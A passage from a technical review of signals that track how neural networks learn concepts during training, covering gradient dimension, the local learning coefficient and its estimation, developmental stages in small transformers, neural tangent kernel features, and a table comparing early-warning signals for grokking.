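where N is the number of weights and D is the gradient dimension. If D is 1, doubling the number of weights doubles the largest avalanche. D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards, so doubling N multiplied the largest avalanche by about 1.9 and then by 2.3. Independent random gradients gave 0.99, whatever the shape of the graph. Wang concludes that training makes gradients in different parts of a network more strongly related.

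D describes the change but doesn't give early warning of it. It crossed 1 around the time accuracy jumped, and Wang reports no lead time. Separating the values before and after the jump also requires knowing when each network's accuracy jumped. And D can't be measured in a single run, because it describes how avalanche size changes with network size.

The task is also very small, with networks of 81 to 2,001 weights learning XOR, a function with four possible inputs. They are tested on the same four examples they train on, so the jump is the moment when a network fits its training data, not grokking in the usual sense. Training also used the redistributed gradients, which turned each update by about 30 degrees. Wang cites a companion study in which D still crossed 1 when the measurement had no effect on training. That study also found the same pattern in a transformer that grokked addition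 modulo 59.

### The local learning coefficient

Near a minimum, some changes to the weights raise the loss quickly and others hardly affect it. A landscape with many directions of the second kind is called degenerate. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this by how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, for small ε,

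V(ε) ∝ ε^LLC

Three losses with a single weight w show how this works:

| Loss near the minimum | Width of the region with loss up to ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Does not shrink | 0 |

Reducing ε a hundredfold makes the region ten times narrower for w² but only about three times narrower for w⁴, so a lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape. If the loss is a sum of such terms, one per weight, their LLCs add. The LLC can therefore also be read as a measure of the model's complexity, to which weights that don't affect the loss contribute nothing.

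The curvature at the minimum can't replace it, because w⁴ and a constant both have zero curvature at w = 0 but different LLCs.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. From the current weights w*, they repeatedly take small steps that lower the loss, add random noise and pull the weights back towards w*. This procedure visits weights w with a probability proportional to

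exp(−s·loss(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

where s sets how strongly the samples favour low loss and γ sets how closely they stay to w*. The estimate is then

LLC ≈ s × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If the loss is w² and the pull is negligible, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2s), which gives the correct estimate of 1/2. In a degenerate landscape, the samples can spread out without raising the loss much, so the estimate is lower.

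The definition applies only at a minimum, and a network in training is usually not at one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still uses the estimator throughout training, and reports that the estimator is stable when the pull towards w* is strong enough.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two layers, about 3 million weights and no MLPs. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage.

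| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common phrases of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

A head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads do this to continue repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head has marked "Dalloway" as a token that came after "Mrs". In the second, an induction head uses that mark to locate "Dalloway" and raises the score of "Dalloway" as the next token. When these heads formed, the model also became better at using earlier text to predict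 later text.

The order matches what Ge and colleagues saw in Pythia, where token statistics came first and induction features much later. An earlier sign of the induction heads also appeared in the second stage, when the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from a shared subspace. This happened before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. But measuring it requires knowing which heads will end up in the circuit.

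The stages can be identified only in hindsight, because recognizing a plateau, like recognizing a peak, requires later checkpoints, and the smoothing uses checkpoints on both sides of each point. Detecting the stages during training would need a rule for deciding when the curve has levelled off. Hoogland and colleagues report neither such a rule nor a lead time.

The match between stages and skills could also be a coincidence, since many things change over thousands of training steps and a search through several measures is likely to find something in any stage. But runs with other seeds produced similar boundaries, and the search found nothing in the last stage, which makes coincidence less likely. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would help determine whether the match is real.

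A second model shows how the LLC can reveal changes that the average loss hides. This transformer, with about 50,000 weights, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, and learned to do so between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. During this period the LLC fell and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these zero weights explain part of the fall in the LLC, because nearby weights no longer affect the output.

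The LLC also fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the previous-token heads were forming, so the LLC doesn't always rise when a model gains a new ability. The authors can't fully explain this fall, and they call for experiments to test whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

### From a change to a direction

A single local learning coefficient (LLC) for the whole network can't show which concept formed. Researchers can narrow the measurement by varying only part of the network while sampling, such as one attention head, or by measuring the loss on one kind of text. Hoogland and colleagues describe this refined LLC as giving a more detailed picture of development. For example, if the coefficient for one head changes on computer code but not on ordinary prose, researchers know to examine that head on code.

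Susceptibilities go a step further by estimating how a part of the network would respond to a small shift in the data, such as slightly more legal text. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses them to interpret small language models, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies them to the five-stage language model in the table. The second paper computes them for individual tokens from four sampling chains of 100 draws each. Repeating that at every measurement in a large training run would take considerable compute. Both methods locate a change in a component or a kind of text, which narrows the search for a concept direction but does not identify one.

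In the exploratory project *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, Dabbah and Boag (2024) altered a network according to a chosen direction in activation space and estimated the LLC of the altered network. They found that they could use the estimates to distinguish SAE features from random directions. The method requires a known direction, so it could help check a candidate after an alarm but would not find new candidates.

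A more direct method used the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with an entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry is calculated by multiplying the gradients of the network's outputs for the two inputs, weight by weight, and adding up the results. When an entry is large and positive, a small training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. The kernel's main eigenvectors are therefore the patterns across inputs that the network can change most easily. The theory is exact for certain very wide networks unlike those used in practice, but *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* describes the conjecture that the kernel of an ordinary trained network can still approximate what the network has learned.

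For modular addition, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that the kernel's eigenvalue spectrum has sharp drops and that the eigenvectors above each drop match the waves the network uses. It also proposes using changes in the eigenvalues during training to diagnose grokking. A later version of the paper adds a one-layer transformer, whose frequencies differ from seed to seed, and reports interpretable eigenvectors in Gemma-3-270M, a trained language model.

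In modular arithmetic, a gap opens in the kernel's eigenvalues after the network has learned the features, and the kernel's eigenvectors turn towards those features during learning. *Progress Report* (Lin, November 2026) describes an attempt to find out by theory whether these two observations should hold more widely. Lin, the researcher behind this work, now gives the kernel a lower priority as a way of finding features. The match in modular addition still stands, but it is no longer a good reason to expect a general method. In any case, a gap that opens after the features have formed would confirm that they had formed, not give advance warning.

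### Comparing the signals

The reported lead times aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different operations and different amounts of training data. The entropy alarm gave 1,020 steps of warning in networks that grokked after about 14,400 steps, and ILDR gave 950 in networks that grokked after about 5,100. Comparing the alarms properly would require running them all on the same networks and scoring them by the criteria set out earlier.

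| Signal | What it requires | Reported lead | Does it identify a direction? | Was the rule fixed beforehand? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | Unlabelled inputs | 1,020 steps on average in modular addition | No | Not the 0.609 threshold | One-layer transformers on arithmetic and S₅ |
| ILDR | Labelled held-out inputs | 950 steps on average in modular multiplication | Only between classes that already have labels | Yes, using one preliminary seed | Small transformers on arithmetic and S₅ |
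| Commutator defect | Training batches with their answers | 200–112,000 steps on SCAN and Dyck | No | Yes, in earlier work on arithmetic | A 1.5-million-weight transformer on SCAN |
| Gradient dimension | Networks of several sizes | None | No | No | XOR, and modular addition in a companion study |
| Local learning coefficient | Training data and many sampled sets of weights | None | No, although refined versions can point to a component | No, the stages come from the finished curve | A 3-million-weight model trained on ordinary text |
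| Neural tangent kernel | Gradients of the outputs for many inputs | None | Sometimes | It has no alarm rule | A finished 270-million-weight language model |

None of the three signals with a reported lead has been shown to work on a language model learning from ordinary text. Spectral entropy would be the easiest to try on such a model, because it needs no labels and added less than 1% overhead to training in the small transformers. But the enormous activation values described earlier could dominate it. If one axis out of 768 holds 92% of the variance, as in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, H can't exceed about 0.12, however evenly the rest is spread. A researcher would have to remove that axis first. After an alarm, they could compare the main axes of the covariance matrix before and after the change, and look at the inputs that differ most along any new axes.
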